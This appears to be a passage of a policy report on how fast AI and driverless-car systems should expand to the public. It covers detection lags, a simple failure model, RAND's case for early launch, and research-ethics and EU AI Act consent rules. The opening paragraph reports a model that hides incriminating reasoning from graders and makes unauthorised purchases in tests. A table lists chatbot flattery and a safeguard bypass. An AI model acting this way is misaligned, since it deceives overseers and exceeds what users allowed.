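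For the next major model, the simulation instead suggested less misbehaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol across more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. However, the graders relied on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely to include incriminating information there, so some of the fall could be misbehaviour that the graders missed. Much of the fall is probably real, because Astra also did better in tests of its actions. In simulated workplaces, without the usual instructions about when to ask for approval, it caused unintended outcomes such as unauthorised purchases in 3.4% of cases, compared with 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

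## Whether faster expansion finds failures sooner

A larger pool of users runs into a rare failure sooner, but the developer may take just as long to understand what went wrong. Extra users help if the developer is waiting for more reports, but if engineers need a month to investigate, faster expansion mostly increases the number of people who run into the failure during that month.

### The cases compared

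Times in the table run from the first known occurrence of the failure unless the cell gives another starting point.

| Failure | Exposure when it appeared | Time to recognition | Time to a halt or fix | Who found it | Did growth continue meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False braking, FSD 10.3 | Up to 11,704 cars | Under a day | Under a day | Customers | No |
| Missing visibility warnings, FSD | Unknown | Unknown | No halt; work on an update began 7 months after the fatal crash | Tesla, after the fatal crash | Yes |
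| Closed freeway lanes, Waymo | Unknown | 9 days | 38 days | Unknown | Unknown |
| Deleted files, Windows | Unknown | About 3 months | About 3 months | Testers | Yes |
| Crashing computers, CrowdStrike | About 8.5 million computers | Under 78 minutes | 78 minutes | Unknown | Yes, until the halt |
| Quota fault, Google Cloud | Every region | Within 10 minutes | 40 minutes, longer in some regions | Google's engineers | Rollout already complete |
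| Hostile replies, Bing | Unknown | Unknown, at most 3 months | About 3 months | A user in India | Yes |
| Flattery, GPT-4o | Up to 500 million weekly users | About 3 days | About 5 days | Users | Yes, until everyone had it |
| Memory bug, Claude Code | Unknown | Unknown | 15 days | Users | Unknown |
| Safeguard bypass, Fable 5 | Unknown | Within 3 days of launch | 3 days after launch | Amazon researchers | Unknown |

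Pool size has no clear relationship with time to recognition in these cases. Fewer than 12,000 cars revealed the false braking within a day, while a much larger pool of FSD drivers did not quickly reveal the missing warnings. How easily people could notice the failure seems to matter more. But the cases differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of size, and the exposure is unknown in six of the ten. The table also leaves out failures that nobody has recognised yet, so typical detection lags are probably longer than those listed.

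The Windows and Bing cases offer some support for expansion, because Microsoft acted on the early testers' complaints only after the wider releases. But following up on those complaints right away would have been faster.

### A model of speed and lag

Suppose a failure occurs once in every million uses. One service handles 100,000 uses a day, so it has a failure every 10 days on average. Another handles 10 million and has ten failures a day. Each developer halts its service 30 days after the first failure, however many more occur. If p is the failure rate, u the number of uses a day and L the lag in days, the expected number of failures by the halt is:

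1 + puL

That gives 4 failures for the smaller service and 301 for the larger one, even though the larger service has its first failure, and therefore halts, about 10 days sooner.

Now suppose the developer needs five usable reports to recognise the failure, and only 1% of failures produce one. Both services will have about 500 failures before detection (5 ÷ 0.01), which will take 5,000 days at the smaller service and 50 at the larger one. Faster expansion therefore multiplies the harm when investigation takes a fixed time, but mainly makes it happen sooner when detection depends on the number of reports.

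Most developers face both kinds of delay. The last row of this table adds a 30-day investigation after the fifth report.

| | 100,000 uses a day | 10 million uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| Failures by the halt, with a fixed 30-day lag | 4 | 301 |
| Failures before the fifth usable report | 500 | 500 |
| Days until the fifth usable report | 5,000 | 50 |
| Failures by the halt, with both delays | 503 | 800 |

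The two services have the same risk per use. With both delays, the larger service has 59% more failures than the smaller one but halts more than 13 years sooner.

A small pilot offers little protection against such a failure. At 100,000 uses a day, users would encounter it about nine times in 90 days, and the developer would have only a 9% chance of getting a usable report. Expanding after the pilot would be hardly safer than expanding at once. If half of all failures produced a usable report, a slow expansion would be much more useful, because the developer could expect five reports after about 100 days and ten failures.

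If the smaller service's daily use doubles every week from the day of the first failure, instead of staying constant, the service will have about 20 failures during a fixed 30-day lag rather than 4. About half of them will come in the last week. If use doubles only once in that time, it will have about five. The danger of rapid growth therefore depends on how many times the pool can double before the developer responds. Freezing the pool as soon as someone reports a serious, unexplained failure would prevent much of the extra harm. This was hardly possible with GPT-4o, because the release took two days and recognizing the problem took about three.

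In an economic model of software release and pricing, August and Niculescu (2013) found that better reporting by users can make a later release preferable.

### The argument that waiting costs lives

The model includes only the harm from failures, but delay can also cause harm if the new system is safer than what people use now. RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, 2017) makes this argument for driverless cars. It compares allowing sales once the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the scenarios.

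| | Early launch | Late launch |
|---|---|---|
| Year of launch | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch | 10% better than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Later improvement | About 90% better by 2035 | Little left to gain |
| Time to reach 80% of US miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Kalra and Groves examined 500 scenarios, and waiting did not save more lives in the long run in any of them. At best, waiting saved about as many lives, and at worst it led to more than half a million additional deaths. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband ran a driverless-vehicle company at the time and said he had no influence on the report.

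Airbags are an example of a safety technology that improved after its release. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) cites an estimate that airbags had killed 320 people by 2009. NHTSA estimates that frontal airbags saved 50,457 lives between 1975 and 2017. Waiting until no airbag could kill anyone would probably have caused far more deaths than it prevented.

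Most of the gain in RAND's early scenario comes from improvement and adoption after launch. About 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016. Driverless cars covering a tenth of the miles would save about 370 lives a year if they were 10% safer than human drivers, and about 3,300 if they were 90% safer.

These scenarios compare launches 20 years apart, so they are weak evidence about whether a fleet should grow tenfold in a month or in a year. Growing too fast could also cause a long delay. *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says* (Said, 2017) quotes Groves's warning that if the public is not ready for the first deaths, the technology might be "put on ice for 20 years".

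RAND's figures allow a rough comparison of the two risks. The 20-year delay results in 520,000 additional deaths, or about 2,200 per month. If the number of deaths is proportional to the length of the delay, a one-month pause is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of a 20-year freeze by more than one in 240, or about 0.4 percentage points. Kalra thought the best launch date probably lay between the two extremes.

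### Whether the cars are safer at launch

RAND's argument assumes that the cars are already safer than human drivers at launch, but that is hard to establish. Kalra told Said that "no one yet knows how we will demonstrate that level of safety". RAND's more permissive threshold is also much harder to verify than a stricter one. A fleet 10% safer than human drivers would have only about a 7% chance of meeting Kalra and Paddock's benchmark of 275 million miles without a death, compared with 74% for a fleet 90% safer.

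In 2021, the vehicle-safety researcher Philip Koopman listed as a myth the claim that delaying driverless cars amounts to killing people. Critical Link's *Autonomous vehicles myths according to Philip Koopman* (2021) placed the safety benefits in the "long-promised future". The evidence has improved since then, but people still disagree about how far it extends. Zipper's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) answered that we don't know, and The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* rejected that answer. Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, wrote in December 2025 that only one company had published enough data for a rigorous analysis. The evidence is good for Waymo on city streets, but it does not establish that driverless cars in general are safer.

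Expansion can also move a fleet onto streets where crashes are more common. Scanlon and colleagues describe a study of a driverless fleet in San Francisco that first operated in areas with a lower crash rate than the county average. After its commercial launch, the fleet drove more in dense areas, and the expected crash rate for human drivers on the same mix of streets was more than 30% above the county average. A fleet that expands this way may therefore need to become safer to keep the same crash rate.

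Kalra compares early driverless cars to new human drivers, whom we allow on the road partly because they need experience to improve. Koopman's thought experiment in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* suggests why that comparison may fail at scale. If every car in a city drove like an average 18-year-old, the roads could become much more dangerous, because such drivers are now a small minority and others often compensate for their mistakes. A small fleet of early driverless cars could be tolerable for the same reason, but a large one might not be.

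Koopman also imagines that driverless cars cut US road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that every victim is a child hit at a school crossing by a speeding car that ran a red light. Few people would accept that outcome just because the total had fallen. But in Koopman's view, once a car is safer than human drivers on average, it should not be held back just to improve that average further, though it must still meet other requirements, such as not shifting risk onto pedestrians.

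Cheaper travel could also lead people to travel more. If driverless cars were 10% safer per mile but people travelled 12% further, deaths would rise slightly. RAND's model can account for this because its users enter their own assumptions about travel demand.

### Whether use makes the cars safer

The other main premise is that the cars need widespread use to improve. Kalra and Groves consider rapid improvement implausible without it. *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development*, a post on the driverless-car blog 4brad, likewise predicts that early improvements will come mostly from driving on real roads, though simulators can also help. It adds that developers can often learn from each other's serious mistakes because these happen in public.

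RAND's scenarios do not test whether more driving produces safer software. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, explain that the model's users assume how fast safety will improve, and the model calculates the resulting deaths. Agreement among 500 scenarios shows that the conclusion is less sensitive to the particular numbers, but it is not evidence that more driving causes the improvement.

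Research on conventional software gives the premise some support. To go from 10% safer than human drivers to 90% safer, a fleet must reduce its death rate ninefold. Under the k/t law of Brady and colleagues, that would take nine times as much cumulative exposure. If the fleet improved as slowly as the command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini studied, it would take about 65 times as much. Widespread use would provide that exposure much sooner than a test fleet could. But both calculations assume that developers keep finding and fixing faults, which Waymo did not manage to do with closed freeway lanes.

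Waymo's record also suggests that widespread use may be less necessary than Kalra and Groves thought. With only about 1,200 cars, Waymo achieved a 96% reduction in injury crashes at intersections, which is much closer to RAND's standard for a late launch than to the one for an early launch. This result is weak evidence about deaths or freeway driving. If other companies can do the same, the case for selling driverless cars widely while they are only slightly safer than people is much weaker.

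### Are all bugs shallow with enough testers?

Open-source developers, who share their code and let others modify it, have their own argument for large groups of testers. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, Raymond (1997) argued from the history of the Linux operating system that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". The longer version of this claim, quoted in Loyola University Chicago's *The Cathedral and The Bazaar*, is that with enough beta testers and co-developers, somebody will quickly characterise almost every problem and the fix will be "obvious to someone".

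Co-developers are an important part of this claim. A Linux user could read the code, find the faulty line and send in a correction. Tesla drivers and ChatGPT users usually cannot do any of that. A million more ordinary users can notice problems, but very few of them can explain the cause. The company's own staff have to find it, and the number of staff does not automatically grow with the number of users.

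Bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws, are a fairer test because their participants are skilled. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) analysed 35 such programmes. The number of bugs found rose with the number of researchers to the power of 1.10, so a programme with twice as many researchers found about 2.14 times as many bugs. The weekly rate of discovery fell to about a quarter of its first-week level by week 32.

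Maillart and colleagues think each person brings a particular combination of skills and soon runs out of faults they can find with it. They therefore recommend recruiting new people over trying to retain those who have already done well. This is good evidence that variety matters, but it does not prove that recruiting more people causes more discoveries, because well-known companies or those with more faults may attract more researchers.

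Skilled attention is also limited. In the same data, each new programme launched in a given month was associated with roughly one fewer report to each existing programme. If several AI companies expand their betas at once, they may likewise compete for the same few people who are good at finding faults.

### Studies of user numbers and release speed

Avaya, which makes business telephone systems, has some of the most direct data on how user numbers affect the defects found. *Customer Quality Improvement of Software Systems* (Hackbarth, Mockus and colleagues, 2014) used records of 272,000 installations and upgrades. The number of defects customers found rose linearly with the number of installed systems. This is faster than the logarithmic growth that Brady and colleagues predict for one program, perhaps because the Avaya data cover many releases, each with new faults.

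Fewer than 1% of Avaya's customer service requests were confirmed to be software defects. Many of the rest were probably ordinary requests for help, but staff still had to sort through them. Doubling the number of customers could therefore double the sorting as well as the number of defects found.

Hackbarth and colleagues note that later installations of a release go more smoothly because developers have fixed the early defects. Suppose 10,000 customers install a system with a fault that affects 2% of them until a fix arrives after three months. The fault will affect 200 customers if they all install the system in the first month, but 50 if they install it at a steady rate over a year. Mockus and Weiss, in *Interval quality*, similarly found in several telecommunications products that a company can control the quality its customers experience both while developing a product and while deploying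 it.

Other studies examine how often a company releases new versions. In 2011, Mozilla moved its Firefox browser from roughly yearly major releases to one every six weeks. Each version went to groups of about 100,000, 1 million and 10 million users before reaching more than 100 million. *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?*, by Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues, found no significant change in the number of bugs reported after release, adjusted for the length of the release cycle. Developers fixed bugs faster, but the browser typically crashed sooner after a user opened it.

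Fixing bugs faster did not necessarily get the fixes to users sooner. *Does the duration of rapid release cycles affect the bug handling activity?* (2021) summarises a study of 72,114 Firefox issue reports, in which fixes took longer to reach a release after the move to rapid releases. Khomh and colleagues mention about 2,600 Firefox bug reports that nobody had touched in the five months after one release. More frequent releases are of limited use if staff cannot keep up with the reports.

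Uber engineers Zhao, Liu and Deb (2019) studied rollout speed more directly in *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework*. In their example, a feature goes to 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% and then 100% of users over five days. They tested three rules for moving to the next stage: after a fixed time, once there are enough data to detect a given decline, or when the estimated risk is acceptable. An algorithm monitors measures such as crashes and successful logins throughout. This works for faults it can detect within days, but under the example schedule, a fault that takes a month to recognise would reach everyone before it was found.

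None of these studies isolates the effect of expansion speed on how soon developers recognise rare failures. The Avaya study concerns the number of installations, the Firefox studies concern the frequency of releases, and Uber's tests cover only problems that show up in automatic measurements.

*SQR* (2018) reports that LinkedIn's staff used more than 300 different sequences for widening access to their experiments in 2015. Comparing the fast sequences with the slow ones could mislead, because staff may move faster with changes they think are safe. A company that releases software frequently could get better evidence by randomly assigning releases to a fast or slow schedule and comparing how many users each fault affected before engineers recognised it. But if one release in 200 had a serious rare fault, even 2,000 releases would provide only about ten faults to compare.

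## Whether the public can serve as test subjects

A company that randomly assigned its releases to a fast or slow schedule would be experimenting on its users. Companies often call beta users testers already, but whether a company can learn anything from a release is a separate question from whether it treats the people exposed to it as a researcher should treat research subjects. The answers can differ. Facebook once ran a well-designed experiment on people who didn't know they were in it, and a driver can knowingly join a beta from which the developer learns very little.

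### What makes a release a test

A real test needs a question stated in advance, a record of the outcomes, something to compare them with, a rule for stopping the test, and someone with the power to stop it. Three releases described earlier only partly met these criteria.

| | FSD Beta, to early 2023 | Waymo on freeways, 2026 | GPT-4o A/B test, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | None announced | None announced | Do users prefer the new version? |
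| Recorded outcomes | Crashes and interventions, incompletely | Every trip | Ratings and return visits, but not harm |
| Comparison | Manual driving, often on different roads | Human crash rates on city streets | The previous version |
| Stopping rule | None announced | None announced | None announced |
| Power to stop | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three companies could stop, but none had said publicly what would make them stop. If Waymo had promised in June 2026 to leave the freeways if a car entered another closed lane, its cars would have left in October, before the three entries near Burlingame. That rule may be too strict for a large fleet, but without any rule the company has to decide after each incident, when stopping is expensive and the latest failure can look like an exception.

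Philosophers disagree about how far the word "experiment" applies outside a laboratory. *Editors' Overview*, which introduces a collection of papers on the subject, describes Kroes's argument that control loses its usual scientific meaning when the thing under study includes society. A car company can still make a useful comparison because it controls which software each car runs, where the cars go and how many there are, even though it can't control who steps into the road.

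The quality of a test also affects whether it is ethical. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) quotes a principle from medical ethics: "Valid science is a fundamental ethical requirement". If a beta can't answer a question, the developer can't justify its risk by the knowledge it might produce, and has to justify the release by the product's benefits alone, as with any other product.

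### What research ethics requires

The main American statement of research ethics is the Belmont Report of 1979, which the US health department publishes as HHS's *Read the Belmont Report*. A national commission wrote it after scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left black men with syphilis untreated long after an effective treatment became available. It sets out three principles:

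- respect for persons, which requires informed consent
- beneficence, which requires a favourable balance of risk and benefit
- justice, which requires a fair choice of subjects

A federal regulation called the Common Rule puts these principles into practice. Before a study begins, an independent ethics board must check, among other things, that researchers have minimised the risks, that the expected benefits justify the remaining risks, and that subjects will give informed consent. Subjects can leave at any time without penalty. The rule mainly covers research that federal agencies conduct or fund, so a private company testing its own product usually falls outside it.

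The commission defined research as an activity designed to test a hypothesis and contribute to general knowledge, so a procedure does not become research just because it is new or untested. A company that sends an untested update to everyone may therefore not be doing research. It may be doing research if it carefully compares the update with the old version and publishes the results. A rule based on this definition can thus put more duties on the more careful company.

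*Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* notes that random assignment alone may not make an evaluation count as research, and that small changes to ordinary medical care may count as quality improvement instead. The Belmont Report, however, calls for formal research on radically new procedures at an early stage. Software that steers a car through a city seems closer to a radically new procedure than to a small change in ordinary care. But the Belmont commission expressly declined to make policy on "social experimentation" and left the problem to a successor.

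### Drivers, pedestrians, chatbot users and victims of misuse

The protections of research ethics apply very unevenly to the people a public beta can harm.

| Person | Informed consent | Risk and benefit | Independent review | Freedom to withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying driver | Partial | Takes a risk and gets the product | None before release in the US | Yes |
| Pedestrian | None | Takes a risk and may get safer streets | Only if the cars need a permit | Almost none |
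| Chatbot user | Weak | Gets the product, but the risk is much higher for some | Usually none | Can leave, but often can't choose a version |
| Third party harmed by misuse | None | Takes a risk and may get better-defended software | Rare | None |

The paying driver comes closest to being a willing subject. Tesla frankly warned its first beta testers that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time". But consent also requires understanding, and the name "Full Self-Driving" suggests something the product can't do. The Belmont Report says it might sometimes be suitable to test whether subjects have understood the risks. Tesla selected testers by how they drove, but a short quiz on what the software couldn't recognise, such as road debris and construction zones, would have been a better check on their consent.

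A driver can withdraw by switching FSD off, but a pedestrian can avoid the cars only by staying away from the streets where they drive, and may not know which cars are using the software. Buying a car doesn't entitle a driver to accept that risk on a stranger's behalf.

If a driverless car is less likely to hit people than the human driver it replaces, it makes the street safer even for a pedestrian who objects to it. This is a good argument for Waymo on city streets, but a weak one for a system whose safety the developer is still trying to establish.

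Chatbot users have usually accepted terms of service, but few will have read them with an experiment in mind. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* notes that users of social media platforms aren't asked to consent to A/B tests and rarely know about them. It describes the risk as usually minimal, since most tests compare things like the wording or format of a message.

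Telling users exactly what a test is about can spoil it. If OpenAI had told people that one version of GPT-4o might flatter them, they would have rated its answers differently. The Belmont Report allows researchers to withhold such information under three conditions: doing so is truly necessary for the study, the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and there is an adequate plan to tell subjects afterwards where appropriate. A test of button colours easily meets the condition on risk, but a test of a chatbot's personality might not, because some users are suicidal or losing touch with reality. OpenAI had not recognised the danger of the April 2025 update, so it was not hiding a known risk, but it had received worrying emails from users the month before.

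Some of these users also have less capacity to consent. A person in a manic episode may have accepted the terms of service months earlier, when well. People with diminished autonomy are entitled to extra protection under research ethics. A company can provide this without knowing in advance who they are, for example by stopping a test if signs of distress rise in one group.

Third parties harmed by misuse have the least protection. If criminals use a language model to break into a hospital's computers, the patients may never have heard of the model, and the developer could not have asked for their consent because nobody knew who the victims would be. Their protection has to come from safeguards, vetting of users and outside review. The US government's involvement in the GPT-5.6 preview was a form of review before general release, but the public had no say in it and the criteria were unclear.

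### The Facebook emotion experiment

For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 users saw in their News Feed, the stream of posts from friends and others. It hid some of the positive posts from one group and some of the negative posts from another. For control groups, it hid a similar share of posts at random. Researchers from Facebook and Cornell University then counted the positive and negative words in the posts these users wrote and published the results in 2014.

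People who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones. Those who saw fewer negative posts did the reverse. The largest effect was about one word in every thousand. Word counts are also a rough measure of mood, since people may have just matched the tone of their friends' posts.

The experiment was a better test than most public betas because it had a clear question, recorded outcomes, random assignment and a fixed end. The dispute was about consent. The researchers argued that users had given informed consent by agreeing to Facebook's data use policy when they opened their accounts. *Forbes* then reported that Facebook had added "research" to the uses listed in that policy four months after the experiment. Even if the word had been there, a general policy would not have told users that Facebook might try to change their mood, or how to avoid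 it.

Independent review also failed. Cornell's ethics board decided that the experiment fell outside its programme because Facebook had run it for its own purposes. The journal later published an expression of concern. It acknowledged that Facebook, as a private company, had no duty to follow the Common Rule, but said the company's practices might not have been fully consistent with informed consent and the chance to opt out. *The ethics and editorial challenges of internet-based research*, by journal editors, describes similar uncertainty about consent and ethics approval in many other online studies.

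Facebook's defenders pointed out that it already used an algorithm to choose which posts people saw. Any change to that algorithm could affect users' moods, and Facebook made such changes without asking anyone or publishing the effects. This is a fair point about the company's ordinary business, but it doesn't show that consent was unnecessary, because making a change that might upset people is different from making one to find out whether it does.

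Facebook could also have asked for volunteers without revealing the experiment's purpose, then explained it to them afterward. It had 1.23 billion users by the end of 2013, so if only one in 100 had agreed, it would have had about 12 million people to choose from. Volunteers may differ from other users, but random assignment among them would still have given a fair comparison.

Researchers can also observe people without manipulating them. Ferrara and Yang (2015), in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, studied a random sample of Twitter users and the posts they had been exposed to during one week. Observation is weaker evidence of cause and effect than an experiment, because cheerful people may follow other cheerful people, and friends may react to the same news. Ferrara and Yang used a statistical model to allow for some of these explanations, whereas random assignment deals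 with all of them at once.

### Why people object to comparing two acceptable policies

Part of the anger at Facebook may come from a general dislike of experiments. In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) asked people to judge a decision-maker who gave everyone policy A, gave everyone policy B, or randomly assigned people to A or B to learn which worked better. In one example, a hospital director wanted doctors to follow steps that prevent infections. The director could print the steps on the doctors' badges, display them on posters, or try both and compare the results.

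Across 16 studies with 5,873 participants, people often judged an experiment comparing two policies less appropriate than imposing either one on everyone. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* calls this the "A/B illusion". People objected even when there was no reason to prefer one policy to the other. Some seemed to think that imposing a policy on half of a group requires consent but imposing it on everyone does not. Others assumed that experts already know, or should know, what works.

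If both policies are acceptable and nobody knows which is better, the objection is hard to defend. Suppose a chatbot seriously misleads one user in 1,000 each week, and an update doubles that rate. Releasing the update to all 100 million users would seriously mislead 100,000 more people in the first week, and the company might blame the increase on something else. If it instead gave the update to 50,000 people and compared them with 50,000 others, about 50 more people would be misled. The company would see roughly 100 cases against 50, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

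This calculation works only if the company measures whether users are being misled. A comparison that measures only satisfaction, as with GPT-4o, could make the company more confident in releasing the worse version. The argument from Meyer and colleagues also applies only when both options are acceptable on their own. Many people would object to Facebook making everyone's feed gloomier, so they can consistently object to its doing so for a random group.

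Researchers later disagreed about how common the illusion is. In *Critical Condition* (2020), Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn found that people did not dislike a company's experiment more than its worst condition. Meyer's group has since reported further cases in which people approved of both policies but objected to comparing them. The results may differ partly because the researchers measured disapproval differently. Either way, a company can reasonably expect some people to object to a harmless comparison.

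Companies may then be tempted to run experiments in secret, or to skip them and release changes to everyone. In a 2014 letter to *Nature*, Meyer and other ethicists warned that the reaction to Facebook's experiment could lead companies to hide such studies. Secrecy would worsen the problem, because people who discover a hidden experiment have good reason to distrust the next one. A company could instead tell users that it compares versions, let them opt out, and publish what it learns. If people opt out before the company assigns the groups, the comparison among those who stay remains fair.

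### When consent has to be collective

Asking each person for consent works in principle for a chatbot, but not for tests on a public road. Van de Poel gives three reasons why individual consent is often unworkable for new technology. The developer may be unable to identify everyone affected. Even if it could, each person would have a veto, however large the benefit to everyone else. And the information people need to decide may not exist, because some risks are unknown.

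The veto alone would stop almost any road test, because a single objector could keep the cars off streets where everyone else wanted them. Suppose 100,000 people use the streets where a company wants to test its cars, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of refusing. The chance that all of them agree is about one in 22,000.

The engineering ethicists Martin and Schinzinger earlier proposed that a representative group consent on behalf of people with similar interests. Van de Poel replies that requiring the group to be unanimous may still be too strict, while accepting a majority is no longer really informed consent. He therefore replaces individual consent with approval by a democratically legitimate body, which is one of his 16 conditions for responsible experiments.

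| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoid harm | Use other reasonable ways of learning first; monitor risks while protecting privacy; be able and willing to change or stop; contain hazards; expand deliberately; stay flexible; do not weaken society's ability to recover from surprises |
| Do good | Have reason to expect social benefits; make clear who is responsible for what |
| Respect autonomy | Inform people; get democratic approval; let people influence the experiment; let them withdraw |
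| Be just | Exclude vulnerable people, protect them or make sure they benefit; share risks and benefits fairly; reverse harm or compensate for it |

The conditions on justice, influence and withdrawal are there partly to stop a majority from sacrificing a few people for everyone else's benefit. Van de Poel does not intend the conditions as a checklist, and a strong moral reason can override any of them.

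Deliberate expansion matters because of the control dilemma, an idea from David Collingridge. A new technology is easy to change, but its effects are unclear. By the time the effects are clear, the technology may be hard to change because people depend on it. Rapid growth makes this worse, because a product can become hard to withdraw before its slower harms appear. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users objected that the company quickly brought the old model back for paying customers.

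The condition on benefits is the weakest. Van de Poel asks only for a reasonable expectation of benefit, because nobody can precisely weigh the risks and benefits of a technology with unknown effects. That makes sense at the beginning, but almost any product would pass. As evidence accumulates, the public body should be able to ask for more, such as crash rates on the kinds of road where the company wants to expand.

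California's permits for driverless cars come fairly close to this model. Public agencies decide whether a company may operate, and the state DMV can suspend or restrict a permit, as it did with Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in 2026. A pedestrian still can't withdraw alone, but the public can, through these agencies, remove the cars from a type of road. Tesla's FSD beta did not need such a permit because California treats driver assistance differently from autonomous driving, even though pedestrians are exposed to a two-tonne car in both cases.

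Collective approval is also difficult when the risks fall on only part of the public. In August 2023, California let Cruise expand its paid service in San Francisco over the objections of city officials. People across the state may benefit from better driverless cars, but the early risks fall on San Francisco residents, who share the streets with them. A fair process would give the city more influence, though perhaps not a veto, because a veto could recreate the problem with individual consent on a larger scale.

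Public approval must also be informed. For more than a week after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, the DMV left the company's permits in place without knowing about the dragging. An agency that decides on the public's behalf needs at least as much information as a good researcher would give a volunteer, and prompt notice when the risk turns out to be different from what it expected.

### Rules for professional test drivers

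The engineering body SAE International publishes guidance, known as J3018, on testing prototype cars on public roads, including how to train the test driver who sits in the car ready to take over. According to Gardner Web's *SAE Updates Standards for AV Test Drivers*, the original 2015 version largely ignored the role of these drivers. That changed after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018 while its backup driver was watching a television programme on her phone. The 2020 revision draws on an industry group's recommendations for selecting, training and overseeing test drivers.

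SAE International's J3018, *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing* (2020), applies to prototypes at SAE Levels 3 to 5, in which the system does all of the driving while it is engaged. It excludes Levels 1 and 2, in which a human must constantly supervise the system. Tesla's FSD is a Level 2 system, so the guidance does not cover the customers who use it.

As a result, an employee who supervises a prototype robotaxi should have special training, while a customer who supervises unfinished software on the same street needs only an ordinary driving licence, even though their jobs are very similar. Both may watch for hours while nothing goes wrong and then have to react within a second or two. The Uber crash suggests that even paid test drivers can fail to stay alert. Tesla could reply that its driver is always in charge, whereas a Level 3 system is meant to drive by itself, but that legal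 difference doesn't make it easier to stay alert.

Extending J3018 to customers would make the testing safer but not necessarily more informative. The guidance does not cover collecting and keeping data on how the car and the driver perform. A company could follow it closely and still run a test with no clear question, comparison or stopping rule.

### Consent under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act goes further, but only for "high-risk" systems, which include AI for hiring or marking exams and AI in products such as medical devices. Article 60 covers tests of these systems in real conditions before a company puts them on the market. The company must give the authorities a plan that describes the test's objectives, methods, population, duration and monitoring.

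The authority has 30 days to respond, and if it doesn't, the test counts as approved unless national law doesn't allow tacit approval. A test can last six months and be extended once for another six. The company must report any serious incident, and it must reduce the danger immediately or, failing that, suspend or end the test. Article 60 therefore requires most of what makes a release a real test, though not a comparison group. Approval by silence is weak independent review, particularly if the authority has few staff.

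Participants must give informed consent. *Article 61*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists what the company must tell them, including the test's purpose and duration and how to ask for the AI's decision to be reversed or disregarded. They can leave at any time without giving a reason or being penalized, and can have their personal data deleted. Police systems can be tested without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but the test must not harm the people involved.

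Both articles have applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, did not delay them, but it postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. For now, a company that tests a hiring system before selling it needs a plan and the consent of its subjects, while a company that starts selling one without such a test does not yet have to meet the Act's main requirements. Other laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection, still apply to both companies, but this difference gives companies a reason to skip the test.

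Most chatbot betas fall outside Articles 60 and 61 because a general chatbot is not usually a high-risk system under the Act and opening it to the public normally counts as putting it on the market. An update like GPT-4o's could therefore reach every European user without the consent that a small trial of exam-marking software would require.

Cars come under a new Article 60a, which lets each member state decide whether to allow real-world tests of high-risk AI in vehicles, aircraft, machinery and certain other products. A state that allows them must adopt its own framework, which must include a test plan agreed with the authorities and keep Article 60's rules on consent, withdrawal, serious incidents and liability. The framework does not have to keep the rule that the AI's decisions can be effectively reversed, which would be hard for a car to meet because a crash can't be undone.

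The definitions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* describe a subject as a person who "participates" in the test. If this includes everyone the car passes, no road test could get the necessary consent. If it includes only the people in the car, pedestrians have no individual right to refuse, and their protection depends on the plan, the authority that agrees to it, and the framework's general duty to protect health and safety. The narrower reading seems more likely, because the wider one would make Article 60a almost useless for cars. In that case, national authorities will decide for pedestrians, and the Act does not require them to ask the people who live where the cars will drive.
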